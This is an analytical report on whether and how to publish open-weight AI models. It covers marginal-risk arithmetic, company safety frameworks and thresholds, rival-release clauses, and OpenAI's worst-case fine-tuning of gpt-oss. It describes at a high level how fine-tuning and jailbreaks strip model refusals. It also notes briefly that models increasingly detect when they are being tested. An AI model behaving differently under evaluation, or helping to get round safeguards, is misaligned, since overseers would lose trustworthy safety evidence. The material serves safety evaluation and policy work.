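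A developer deciding whether to publish a model needs to forecast when somebody else will publish an equivalent. L, the time until then, differs slightly from the open-weight lag, which measures how far open models have trailed closed ones in the past. If the developer already makes open models, its nearest open competitor may be only weeks behind.

All the numbers in the next table are invented. Harm is measured in incidents, and a month of access for legitimate users is assumed to be worth as much as preventing three incidents. D is zero for now.

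| Months until an equivalent is public | Incidents a month if released | Incidents a month if withheld | Incidents avoided | Benefits forgone | Value of withholding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 10 | 4 | 72 | 36 | +36 |
| 4 | 10 | 4 | 24 | 12 | +12 |
| 4 | 10 | 8 | 8 | 12 | −4 |

Cutting the delay from twelve months to four makes withholding worth a third as much, but withholding is still the better choice. Raising the baseline from 4 incidents to 8 reverses the result, because other public models then make most of the harm possible anyway. Avoided harm and forgone benefits both build up month by month, so a shorter delay reduces both in the same proportion. The case for release is therefore strong if people can already do most of the harm with other models, but weak if it rests only on the expectation that others will catch up in four months.

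The strong argument also applies to the benefits. If similar models are public, legitimate users can use them too, so they lose less when a developer withholds another. If the monthly benefit in the last row fell from three incidents' worth to one, withholding would come out ahead again, by 4. A developer who says that its release adds no risk but brings large benefits has to explain what honest users gain from it that criminals don't. One good answer could be that a bank that refuses to run a Chinese model gains a lot from an American one of the same quality, while a fraudster doesn't care where a model comes from.

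Defences can outweigh everything else in the sum. Suppose software makers use the four months in the last row to fix enough flaws to reduce harm from 10 incidents a month to 9 for the year after an equivalent model appears. That prevents another 12 incidents, more than the delay itself prevented. But the makers can fix those flaws only if somebody finds them, and the withheld model may be the best tool for that. A developer that gives nobody access to its model and shares no findings gets little from D. Tse and colleagues report that, because GLM-5.3 could be misused, Z.AI first had vetted security partners test it in controlled settings, then widened access through an API, and published the weights once it had finished its safety evaluations.

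Counting incidents doesn't work for rare catastrophes. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a release raises the monthly chance of an attack that kills a million people from 1 in 100,000 to 2 in 100,000. A four-month delay would then save 40 lives on average, though in nearly every case no attack would have happened either way. Nobody could detect such a change from past incidents, so estimates have to rely on tests and expert judgement, which are much less certain than incident counts.

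The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, warns that it is hard to estimate how a release will change risk because so much depends on circumstances. Tse and colleagues write that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with existing tools. The formula can show which quantities a developer is arguing about, but the values of R and W are still largely guesses.

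### When several rivals can publish

The effect of withholding a model depends on what other developers decide. Suppose six rivals could each publish an equivalent within a year, and each has a 30 percent chance of doing so, independently of the others. The chance that none of them does, and that withholding therefore keeps the capability out of public hands all year, would be 0.7 to the sixth power, or about 12 percent.

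That understates the value of withholding, because a delay is useful even if a rival eventually publishes a similar model. If each rival's chance of publishing stays the same from month to month, the average delay within that year is about five months. If there are 10 incidents a month when such a model is public and 4 when none is, this delay prevents about 30 incidents, compared with 72 over the full year if no rival published.

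Real developers don't decide independently, because a published training method or a new restriction on chips affects many of them at once. The chance that none of the six published would be 12 percent if they decided independently and 70 percent if they always made the same choice, so the real figure is probably somewhere in between.

Developers also influence each other. If one developer's refusal to publish persuaded the others to cut their chance of publishing from 30 to 15 percent each, the chance that none of them published would rise from 12 to 38 percent. A refusal could instead encourage a rival to publish by leaving it more customers to win. After OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2, Leahy withheld his copy too, but the Brown students published theirs.

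Developers can each reason correctly about their own choice and still produce an outcome that all of them would have wanted to avoid. If seven companies have similar models, each may conclude that one of the others will probably publish, so its own restraint would achieve little. If all seven act on this, they all publish, and each can say afterwards that the capability would have become public anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe's rule, to ask what the whole field should do, was meant to prevent this. But GovAI found that some company policies now let a company lower its safeguards if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones.

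The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by large AI developers, explains why companies want that freedom. A standard fixed at one point in time is clear and consistent, but it could put a developer at a disadvantage if others go ahead with weaker safeguards. This is a fair defence of an individual company, which would lose users to a less careful competitor while the public faced the risk anyway.

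One developer's careful comparison of its model with existing ones does little to restrain the next developer. In the opinion article *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object that OpenAI judged gpt-oss against other existing models, which they call "a moving target". They write that within weeks DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations.

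### How small increases add up

Total risk can grow substantially even if the marginal risk of every release appears acceptable, a concern raised in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Suppose five releases in a row each add 5 percent to the existing risk. Each increase looks minor compared with the previous model, but together they raise the risk by 28 percent (1.05⁵ ≈ 1.28). Fifteen such releases would more than double it.

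Whether a developer's report shows the cumulative increase in risk depends on the baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes two kinds. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for example by assuming only 2023 technology, so a developer using it would report the full 28 percent after the fifth release. With a post-AI baseline, which includes the most dangerous models already available, the developer would report 5 percent each time. The paper finds that developers' safety policies are inconsistent about which they use. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns of a "boiling frog" effect, in which risk rises across the whole field without anyone detecting it.

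That paper also compares marginal risk to a principle in European transport regulation, which says a new system must add no more risk than the best existing ones. A new railway has to match the safest technology in use, so the standard tightens as railways improve. The comparison is useful mainly as a contrast, because a developer using a post-AI baseline compares its model with the most dangerous one already public, and that standard loosens as more dangerous models are released.

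Defenders of open release can reasonably reply that, in any single decision, withholding the sixth model would not undo the first five, and the sixth still adds only 5 percent. A developer held responsible for the whole increase since 2023 might give up a useful release and leave most of the risk in place. The arithmetic also holds only if defences do not change. Tse and colleagues argue that the same capability may be acceptable in a society with good cybersecurity and strict checks on DNA orders but unacceptable in one without them. Open weights can help people build such defences, but they lower the overall risk only if defenders adapt faster than models and attackers improve.

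Somebody still needs to track the total risk. Marginal risk is the right measure for a developer asking what its own restraint would achieve, but governments need to know the absolute level when deciding whether to strengthen defences or seek a limit that binds everyone. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically check whether the cumulative trend calls for a stricter threshold. A developer has little reason to act alone on the result, since most of the increase comes from other companies' models.

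### Why a hosted model is a different baseline

A developer can make an open release look harmless by comparing it with a closed model of the same ability, but an attacker can use the open model more easily even if the two get the same test scores. In the Llama 2 experiment, both versions had much the same knowledge, but Gopal and colleagues found that extracting it from Meta's version took laborious tricks to get around its refusals, while the altered version answered directly. A company that hosts its model can also watch for such tricks and close the accounts of people who try them.

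In the invented example, there were 4 incidents a month without any equivalent model. An equivalent model hosted with safeguards might raise that to 5, and a freely downloadable one might raise it to 8. A developer that treats the hosted model as freely downloadable will think that withholding its own model prevents 2 incidents a month, when it prevents 5.

Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that hosted models are safe. Users can often get around the models' safeguards, and some companies sell fine-tuning that can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. Providers also struggle to tell a criminal looking for software flaws from a programmer checking their own code. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that developers had made safeguards harder to bypass but that attackers still succeeded at a high rate.

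A fair comparison of an open model and a hosted one would test each as an attacker would use it. The open model would have its refusals removed, while the hosted model would keep its safeguards and be tested with the best known methods of bypassing them. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that the gap in dangerous abilities between a model with safeguards and the same model without them grows with the model's size. If so, treating hosted and open models as equivalent becomes more misleading as models get larger.

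An attacker doesn't need the skill to remove a model's refusals, because somebody else can do it once and share the result. Özcan and colleagues report that hundreds of such versions of gpt-oss have appeared. Sites like Hugging Face can take down harmful versions, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers a significant barrier for casual users. A determined user can still find a copy elsewhere.

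### The first open model at a new level

The developer of the strongest open-weight model can't say that a similar one is already public, because the closest equivalents are closed. Once released, the model becomes the baseline that the next developer cites. Kimi K3, for example, got further through a simulated company network than GLM-5.2, so its release gave the public new capability, although the best American models did better still.

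Tse and colleagues would base scrutiny on how a model compares with the best closed models. Releases that exceed them would get the most intensive testing and outside audits, those at the same level would get standard evaluations, and those well below would need only simplified checks. The rule is easy to apply, but on hacking alone it could put K3 in the group with the lightest checks, even though K3 went further than any open model the institutes had reported on. For marginal risk, the strongest model that people can already download is usually the better comparison. Z.AI, which helped write the rule, publishes models just behind the closed ones and would benefit from it. The framework partly makes up for this with fixed limits that no release may cross, whatever else is available.

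Defenders of open release can answer that when open models trail closed ones by months, security teams can use the closed models to find and fix flaws before an open model can exploit them. This defense works for a large software company with access to the best models and automatic updates. It works less well for a hospital running old software, and hardly at all for biological threats, because a vaccine takes much longer to develop than a software fix. It also assumes that the closed models' safeguards won't block this security work, as they did for Hugging Face in July 2026.

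Zhang is sceptical that openness favours defenders, at least in cybersecurity. An attacker needs only one success, while a defender has to cover every weakness, and AI tools are still too unreliable for defenders to trust in their most important systems. Early polling of experts suggests that AI may favour attackers in the short term. The polling reflects opinion rather than measurement and concerns AI in general as well as open models, but it weakens the assumption behind the low rating of 2024.

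### When the argument for release holds

The case for release is strongest when people can already download a model that is as good at the dangerous task, costs about as much to run, and has refusals that are just as easy to remove. Withholding another model then prevents little, unless the delay would give someone time to complete a nearly finished defence. Running costs matter because a small model that works on a laptop may reach people who could never run Kimi K3. The small model's developer should compare it with other models that run on laptops, even if much stronger ones are public.

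The argument that withholding a model achieves little when similar ones are public fails if the only equivalents are hosted models with working safeguards, or if the new model is clearly better than any public one at a task where a single success could kill many people. It is also weak when only two or three developers in the world could publish an equivalent. If two rivals each have an independent 30 percent chance of publishing within the year, the chance that neither does is 49 percent. One developer's example is also more likely to influence the others when there are so few.

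A developer may not know how its model compares with others or what its rivals plan. In that case, waiting a month delays the benefits by a month, but publishing can't be undone. During that month, testers may find problems or a rival may publish first. If a rival does, the developer loses most of its reason to wait. This approach suits a cautious developer with cautious competitors, but it also lets the least cautious developer determine when the others stop waiting.

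## What capability thresholds apply to open-weight releases?

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, set in advance, at which a developer promises to strengthen safeguards or withhold the model. No shared threshold covers open-weight models. Several companies have published their own thresholds, mostly with hosted models in mind, and they usually treat publishing weights as a form of deployment. These promises restrict open release more than their wording suggests, because most safeguards that would make a dangerous model acceptable as a hosted service stop working once people can download it.

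### If-then commitments

Companies set capability thresholds in their frontier safety policies. If a model's tested ability in some field, such as helping to make biological weapons, crosses a set level, the developer applies safeguards it named beforehand. A policy usually has several levels. In Zhang's example, a lower level limits the model to verified users and a higher one keeps it from the public altogether. A company that writes these rules early chooses its safeguards before it has a finished product it wants to sell.

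The research non-profit METR introduced the idea of safety policies with capability thresholds in 2023, and the first policy appeared that September, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. In May 2024, AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, which made the practice of a few firms an industry expectation. Meta signed them and published its framework nine months later. The Center for AI Policy pointed out in *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* that this was not entirely Meta's choice, since the company had promised in Seoul to identify thresholds for "intolerable risk". The group still welcomed Meta's admission that some models may be too dangerous to release, given how hard the company had campaigned for openness. METR eventually counted twelve developers with such a policy.

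### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. It addresses only severe harm, meaning thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model is High if it significantly increases an existing risk of such harm, for example by enabling someone with basic technical training to make a known biological weapon. It is Critical if it creates a new kind of threat, for example by enabling an expert to develop a dangerous new pathogen. OpenAI promises not to deploy a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and to "halt further development" of a Critical model until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards.

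OpenAI does not set a lower threshold for open weights. Releasing an existing model's weights can require a new assessment, and OpenAI tells its testers to consider fine-tuning a model if they expect to publish it. OpenAI describes three ways to stop malicious users: the model refuses harmful requests and resists attempts to trick it, OpenAI monitors use, or only trusted people get access. None of these works once the weights are public, so OpenAI could hardly publish a model rated High under this policy unless it found a safeguard that survives fine-tuning.

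OpenAI no longer tracks the harm that led it to withhold GPT-2. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company had stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI now deals with persuasion partly through rules against using its products for political campaigning, which it can enforce only on its own service.

In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic objected that the policy "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI had not committed to any level of assurance about its safeguards. The critic also objected that OpenAI had yet to work out its response to Critical models. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber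 abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Eleven days later, it was still rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

### Meta drops "Do not release"

Meta's thresholds matter more for open weights because Meta publishes large models. The *Frontier AI Framework* (Meta, February 2025) labelled its three levels "Stop development", "Do not release" and "Release". A model reached the middle level, High, if it gave "significant uplift" towards an attack that could cause a catastrophe. In April 2026 Meta replaced the framework with its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which changed the label for High to "Deploy with mitigations".

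Four months later Meta promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, but comparing the two frameworks doesn't suggest that it changed the wording to permit a release the old version would have forbidden. The 2025 framework also allowed Meta to reduce a High model's risk to moderate and then release it. It applied only to models that matched or exceeded the most advanced ones, so a model that trailed the best closed ones could fall outside it. The 2026 version covers any model trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, a kind of computing threshold that lawmakers also use. It also covers models likely to be as advanced as one that Meta has already judged dangerous without safeguards.

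Meta also lowered its threshold for cyberattacks. The old threshold was an automated break-in at a large company with fully patched systems and the best available security practices, which a reviewer on the Effective Altruism Forum thought very high in *Meta Frontier AI Framework*. The new threshold requires only that the target have the security typical of such a company.

To deploy a High model, Meta has to show that its safeguards hold against realistic attackers. For a hosted model, these are people who try to get around the safeguards through an API, but for an open-weight release Meta also considers attackers who can train the model further. Refusals are a poor defence against further training. "Deploy with mitigations" should therefore come close to "Do not release" for a High model's weights, unless Meta keeps the dangerous knowledge out of the training data. Tse and colleagues call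 such filtering one of the most durable defences available, though an attacker can still supply the missing information in a prompt.

It is less clear whether Meta would apply the rule that strictly. Its example of an acceptable result in biology is a model that refuses or answers safely at least 80 percent of the time on one benchmark and 40 percent under typical attacks. Meta says it may demand more where the form of release adds risk, but gives no separate figure for open weights. Two Meta executives, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, assign the risk level.

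### Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Google DeepMind calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In its February 2025 framework update, Google DeepMind (2025) recommended how securely to protect a model's weights at each level, because "access to model weights allows removal of most safeguards". That reasoning implies a bar on publishing the weights of a model that reaches these levels, since protecting them from theft is pointless if anyone can download them. The latest version of the framework, from April 2026, adds new levels that the company tracks and a stricter security standard. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, welcomes both changes but criticises the company for still relying on internal judgement with little accountability to outsiders.

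Anthropic, which rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2026, keeps all its Claude models closed, so in practice its thresholds affect who may use a hosted model. Zhang cites its decision not to release Claude Mythos to the public as a case of a model crossing a high threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction, and it warned that it might soon be impossible to tell clearly whether a model had crossed the next threshold. This uncertainty affects every policy of this kind, but a company that hosts its model can add precautions and watch what happens, while a company about to publish weights has to decide once, with the same poor evidence.

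### Would the harm happen without this model?

Meta's 2025 framework rated a model Critical, the highest level, if it would "uniquely enable" an attack and Meta could not reduce the risk. Meta defined "uniquely enable" to mean that the attack would not occur "without this particular model". Read literally, this test depends on what other developers have already released. If two companies released equally dangerous models one after the other, only the first could be rated Critical, because attackers could use it instead of the second.

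In 2026 Meta mostly replaced its "uniquely enable" test with one that asks whether a model could "substantially contribute" to an attack, meaning that it is a material factor. Two similar models can both be material factors. The phrase "uniquely enable" remains only in part of the definition of Critical.

Meta also changed the baseline it uses to judge whether a model adds risk. In 2025 it counted a harm as new only if nobody could cause it "with existing tools and resources", which could include other companies' AI. In 2026 it excluded general-purpose AI from the baseline. OpenAI similarly measures help with biological weapons against the tools available in 2021. Both are pre-AI baselines, so a developer can't use the latest Chinese release to show that its own model adds no risk.

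Comparisons with current models continue, though. When Meta runs experiments on how much its model helps people, the control group may use existing AI models. The day before Meta published its revision, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the company wanted to make sure open versions of its new models didn't add "new levels of safety risk", which is a test of marginal risk.

### Clauses about rivals

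OpenAI's framework allows the company to lower its safeguards in a field if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical model in that field without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must also judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it publicly, and remain more protective than the other developer.

A rival's open-weight release is a likely trigger and is easy to confirm, because OpenAI can download the model, remove its refusals and test it. OpenAI can examine a hosted model only from outside. Almost any hosted service is more protective than a free download, so OpenAI could loosen the filters on its own service considerably and still meet the third condition. Releasing its own downloadable model with equally removable safeguards would not meet that condition.

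OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using the clause. Its internal safety group considers the risk from other companies' models whenever it decides whether safeguards are sufficient, and the three conditions don't apply to that judgement. Under its 2025 framework, Meta similarly looked at the safeguards on comparable models when choosing its own, but it left this out of the corresponding passage in 2026.

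The main argument for such clauses is that safeguards also hinder legitimate users. A filter that blocks hacking requests also blocks some legitimate security work, as it did for Hugging Face. Once criminals can download an equally capable model, the filter protects fewer people but still hinders honest users, who may switch to the less careful competitor. A written clause at least requires the company to disclose that it is lowering its standards, when it might otherwise lower them quietly.

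However, a threshold is supposed to restrain a company when its competitors are unrestrained, and the clause relaxes it just then. The company also judges for itself whether lowering its safeguards raises the overall risk, even though it would gain from lowering them. Staying more protective than the least careful developer is also a weak standard, and if several companies adopt it, that developer's choices set the level of protection for all of them.

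The clause is easier to defend for a hosted model than for open weights, because OpenAI can restore a loosened filter the next day but can't recall weights that people have downloaded. A rival's release is therefore a much weaker reason to publish weights than to loosen a filter.

### A framework written for open weights

In November 2026 Tse and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet set out risk thresholds specific to open-weight models. Their framework, by Concordia AI and Z.AI, starts from "red lines" (unacceptable outcomes) and "yellow lines" (early warnings). Both sets of lines come from a general framework that Concordia wrote with the Shanghai AI Lab, and both cover large-scale persuasion as well as weapons and cyberattacks. The framework for open-weight models then uses four dimensions to determine how much extra caution an open release needs.

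| Dimension | What it covers | What changes when weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment environment | Where people run the model, under what rules and oversight | Anyone can run it anywhere, out of the developer's sight |
| Threat source | Who or what could cause harm | Every kind of attacker gets access at once |
| Enabling capability | What the model can do without safeguards | The developer must count what a skilled attacker could add by fine-tuning |
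| Societal resilience | How well a society can withstand and recover from harm | Defenders get the model too |

A model crosses the threshold when the first three together exceed what the fourth can absorb. Tse and colleagues recommend judging this overall rather than calculating it from scores. They distinguish four groups of users, from ordinary people who rely on ready-made tricks to organisations with as much money and computing power as an AI developer.

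The judgement puts a model in one of three zones. In the green zone, the risk is acceptable even for maliciously altered versions, and the developer can publish the weights. In the yellow zone, the developer restricts or delays the release, for example by giving vetted researchers access first or offering an API while it evaluates the weights, much as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3. In the red zone, the model crosses a red line, and the developer suspends or postpones the release. If a published model later turns out to belong in the red zone, hosting sites and other outside defences have to deal with it.

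Tse and colleagues argue that an open-weight model should count as crossing a threshold at a lower measured capability than a closed one. A closed model's safeguards and access controls reduce the risk, so its developer can tolerate more capability. An open-weight model loses most of that protection and is available to more attackers, so the same capability is more likely to cause harm. They accept that outsiders may find and report dangers in open models, which could justify raising the thresholds again over time.

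The conclusion is sound, but a developer who applies it carelessly could count the same danger twice. Suppose a closed model counts as dangerous at 70 points on some test. A developer might set the limit for an open model at 50, to allow for attackers who fine-tune it. If the developer has already tested the model after fine-tuning it as an attacker would, part of that 20-point margin is no longer needed. The remaining reasons for a margin are wider access, lack of monitoring and the chance that attackers do better than the testers. The framework calls for both worst-case fine-tuning and lower thresholds but doesn't specify how large the margin should be.

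Societal resilience is also hard to apply to open-weight releases, because published weights become available in every country at once. A developer that took resilience into account would have to consider countries with weak defences as well as its home market.

### One model, two results

Under Meta's 2026 framework, a model could pass as a hosted service but fail as an open-weight release. Meta first gives the model simple hacking challenges in several categories and measures how likely it is to solve a challenge at least once in ten attempts. If that likelihood is below 75 percent in every category, Meta rates the cyber risk moderate or lower. Meta tests hosted models with suitable tools and supporting software. For open-weight models, and hosted models that customers can fine-tune, it also fine-tunes the model to bring out its abilities.

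The scores below are invented, and every challenge in the model's best category is assumed to be equally hard.

| Step | Hosted service | Download |
|---|---|---|
| Version tested | Model with tools | Model with tools, fine-tuned for hacking |
| Success in a single attempt | 11% | 16% |
| At least one success in ten attempts | 69% | 83% |
| Rating after the simple challenges | Moderate or lower | Provisionally High |
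| Realistic company network | No test required | Takes over the network once in ten attempts, with no alarms |
| Final rating | Moderate or lower | High |
| Decision | Deploy | Withhold, unless safeguards survive further training |

The third row is calculated from the second. A model that succeeds in 11 percent of attempts has a 0.89¹⁰, or about 31 percent, chance of failing ten times in a row, so its chance of succeeding at least once is about 69 percent. The 75 percent limit corresponds to a success rate of about 13 percent per attempt. The decision therefore depends heavily on how well Meta fine-tunes the model. If less thorough fine-tuning had raised the rate only to 12 percent, the model would have scored 72 percent and Meta could have published it.

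This result doesn't require a lower threshold for open weights, because Meta tests the two forms of release differently but holds both to the same limit. Tse and colleagues' approach would also lower the limit for open weights.

### Developers without a published threshold

Most of the companies that make the strongest open-weight models have not published capability thresholds. METR's list of twelve developers with safety policies did not include DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot AI, though the list predates the 2026 revisions and any of the three may have adopted a policy since. Z.AI has co-written a framework, but it consists of recommendations for developers in general and gives no test score at which Z.AI would withhold one of its own models.

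The published thresholds therefore mainly bind companies that already keep their best models closed for commercial reasons. Meta is the main exception, and its framework is the most likely to stop an open release the company would otherwise want to make. Chinese developers' choices still affect the other companies, because a sufficiently capable model from any Chinese developer could meet the first condition of OpenAI's clause about rivals.

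## How are models tested before their weights are published?

Developers have often tested open-weight models the same way as closed ones, by sending the finished model harmful requests and counting how often it refuses. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, object that this measures only the released version, which an attacker can change. They work at OpenAI, and before the company published gpt-oss in August 2025, they retrained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it. Tse and colleagues now regard this kind of worst-case fine-tuning test as necessary before any frontier open-weight release.

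### What a refusal hides

When OpenAI tested the original gpt-oss on harmful requests combined with known jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into answering), the larger version responded safely 98 to 99 percent of the time, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). OpenAI's researchers then trained the model further, rewarding it for complying. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and its scores on general benchmarks held up.

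Attackers can do this with far less effort. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) cites earlier work in which ten harmful examples were enough to make a model start producing harmful answers.

A test also can't measure what a model knows if the model refuses to answer. One of OpenAI's biology tests requires long written answers about the stages of making a biological weapon. The released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused every question, and a model that knew no biology would have scored the same. The retrained version beat the experts' score of about 20 percent.

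Tse and colleagues add that ordinary question-and-answer tests give only a lower bound on what a malicious user could do with a model. Models also increasingly detect when they are being tested, which makes good behaviour in a test less reassuring.

### The attacker OpenAI had in mind

Wallace and colleagues assumed a skilled attacker with good training software, the ability to collect specialist data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. This attacker could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch, but could train an existing one much further. The description fits a well-funded criminal group better than a lone student, and a government could spend much more.

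The researchers tested the 120-billion-parameter model in two fields, biology and cybersecurity. They left out the third field in OpenAI's safety framework, AI that speeds up AI research, because gpt-oss was far below the High threshold and a little extra training was unlikely to reach it. In each field, they removed the model's refusals and then trained it on relevant tasks, with web search for biology and a command line for cybersecurity. They used the same training system that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models, and an outside attacker would not have that system.

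They then compared the retrained gpt-oss with OpenAI's closed model o3, which OpenAI had already rated below High. If gpt-oss did no better than o3, it would presumably be below High too. They also compared it with the open-weight models DeepSeek-R1-0528 (an update of R1), Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking to show how much risk the release would add beyond that of models already available.

### Biology results

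| Test | Expert score | Retrained gpt-oss against experts | Against other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers on making a biological weapon | About 20% | Above | Below o3; level with the three open models |
| Multiple choice on know-how rarely written down | 80% | Below | One point above o3; similar to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% | Below | Below o3; slightly above DeepSeek |
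| Finding errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% | Below | Below o3; clearly above the three open models |

The expert scores were calculated in different ways. On the multiple-choice test, the experts' 80 percent is a group score, which takes the most common answer among them as the group's answer. Every model beat 63 percent, the 80th percentile of individual experts. On published procedures, the models scored below even the median expert's 42 percent.

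SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran four more tests. On average the retrained gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek-R1-0528 with web search.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that publishing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability to what was already public but would not significantly advance it. The result in the last row of the table fits this conclusion least well. Even before any retraining, gpt-oss did significantly better on that test than the other open models. Scientists wrote the test from procedures they had used themselves and that nobody could find online, so it comes closer than the others to measuring the practical knowledge a beginner lacks.

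The baseline also changed during the study. OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek-R1-0528, and SecureBio found the retrained model generally stronger. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out partway through, and OpenAI's follow-up found them competitive with the retrained model. It therefore looked like a smaller advance by August than it would have a few weeks earlier, although its abilities had hardly changed.

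### Hacking results

Retraining barely improved gpt-oss at hacking. OpenAI tested it on professional-level "capture the flag" challenges, in which a contestant breaks into a program or server to find a hidden piece of text. The retrained model scored 3 percentage points below o3, and its gain over the original was within the margin of error. OpenAI also used five small simulated networks, four easy and one of medium difficulty, and no model got through any of them without hints. (The paper implies that some succeeded with hints, while the model card states that none did.)

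Removing refusals and adding web search had produced much of the improvement in biology, but neither helped with the hacking tasks. The original gpt-oss never refused them. The retrained model didn't try to search the web in 74 percent of its attempts, and searching turned up something useful in only 4 percent. It failed mostly for reasons unrelated to security, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach too early.

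An attacker could also try repeatedly. Wallace and colleagues estimated from a fitted curve that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75 percent of them. That might be practical for someone privately searching public code for flaws, but hundreds of failed attempts on a live system would probably attract attention.

These results are weak evidence about open-weight models released since then. Poor planning and time management are general weaknesses that developers work to fix for commercial reasons, and by July 2026 Kimi K3 could sometimes take over a whole simulated company network.

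### What METR checked

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its method before the release. METR published an account of its review in October 2025. It had seen an early draft of the paper, details of the training data, and transcripts from a trial run of the method on o4-mini, another OpenAI model.

OpenAI limited METR's recommendations to those that concerned catastrophic risk, dealt with drawing out dangerous abilities or with further tests, and could be achieved within 14 working days. METR did not assess the model's overall capabilities or whether OpenAI should publish the weights. OpenAI also did not ask METR about attackers with more resources than it had assumed, or about the possibility that a biology start-up would retrain the model heavily for its own work and then publish the result for others to build on.

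METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. It considers that OpenAI carried out five of the six:

- It checked the test on published laboratory procedures again. An earlier version had overestimated the models, so OpenAI fixed it and reran them all.
- It added training material that resembled that test more closely.
- It showed how results changed with more attempts or more computing power.
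- It spelled out the assumed attacker's skills, data and budget.
- It reported results for a version with only the refusals removed.

The sixth was a request for clear criteria for rating a model High, which METR regards as only partly met. OpenAI said it had set thresholds internally in advance, but it did not disclose them or explain how it chose them. The thresholds matter because o3 had already beaten the experts on three of the four biology tests that METR considered, so a High rating could have depended on the remaining one. Outsiders can check the scores, but without the thresholds they can't check whether OpenAI's rating follows from them.

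OpenAI says it adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations, while METR's table adds up to eight, probably because they disagree about the criteria. OpenAI acted on 11 of the 22 recommendations from all outside reviewers. It declined, for example, to rerun every test with software that makes several attempts and keeps the best one, because it expected little further gain.

METR's non-disclosure agreement gave OpenAI the right to approve METR's account of the review. METR says it did not change its conclusions, but it removed a reference to differences between the draft and published papers at OpenAI's request. The review is useful evidence that the method was competent but much weaker evidence that the release was safe, which METR did not claim to show.

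### How far to trust the result

OpenAI used jailbreaks to get answers from the rival open models instead of retraining them, and mostly tested them without web search, so their scores understate what an attacker could get out of them. This makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison, so OpenAI's claim about marginal risk is more believable. The study therefore did not measure how dangerous DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2 or Qwen3 could become, although anyone could already download them.

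The comparison with o3 is less reliable. OpenAI's training data for the two fields was fairly small and included no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. The researchers also didn't restore the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data, which they concede might have improved the model further. The "worst case" is therefore the worst result OpenAI achieved with its chosen methods in the time available.

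The study's biology scores also come from written questions. OpenAI's High threshold concerns whether a model can guide a beginner through carrying out a procedure, and a model that finds errors in a written procedure may not be able to do that. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group then decided that gpt-oss was below High, so the company that wanted to publish the model also set the threshold and judged the result.

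Even so, OpenAI gave outsiders much more to scrutinize than a count of refusals would have. Wallace and colleagues also warned that, if progress continued at a similar pace, even small open-weight models could reach the High level. They thought safe releases would then probably depend on new methods, such as ways to stop users from retraining a model for particular tasks.

### Leaving hazardous material out of training

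It is hard to retrain a model to reveal something it never learned. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues at EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford tested this idea in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training several models from scratch, identical except for their data. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens.

The researchers filtered the data in up to two stages. They first flagged any document containing at least two suspicious terms from a keyword list, and in some versions they then used a small language model to select which flagged documents to keep. The strictest filter skipped the second stage and removed everything flagged, about 8 percent of the main training documents. Filtering used less than 1 percent of the computing power that went into training.

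One study measured hazardous knowledge with a public set of multiple-choice questions on subjects such as virology, as a harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge. Many of the questions were easy to guess, and always picking the longest answer would score 46 percent, so the researchers discarded those that other models could answer from the options alone. The models trained on filtered data knew much less about the hazardous subjects, with no visible loss in other fields.

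The researchers then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had filtered out. The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning for up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as models protected by the best methods applied after training. They also still lacked the filtered knowledge after fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text, which quickly undid those other methods.

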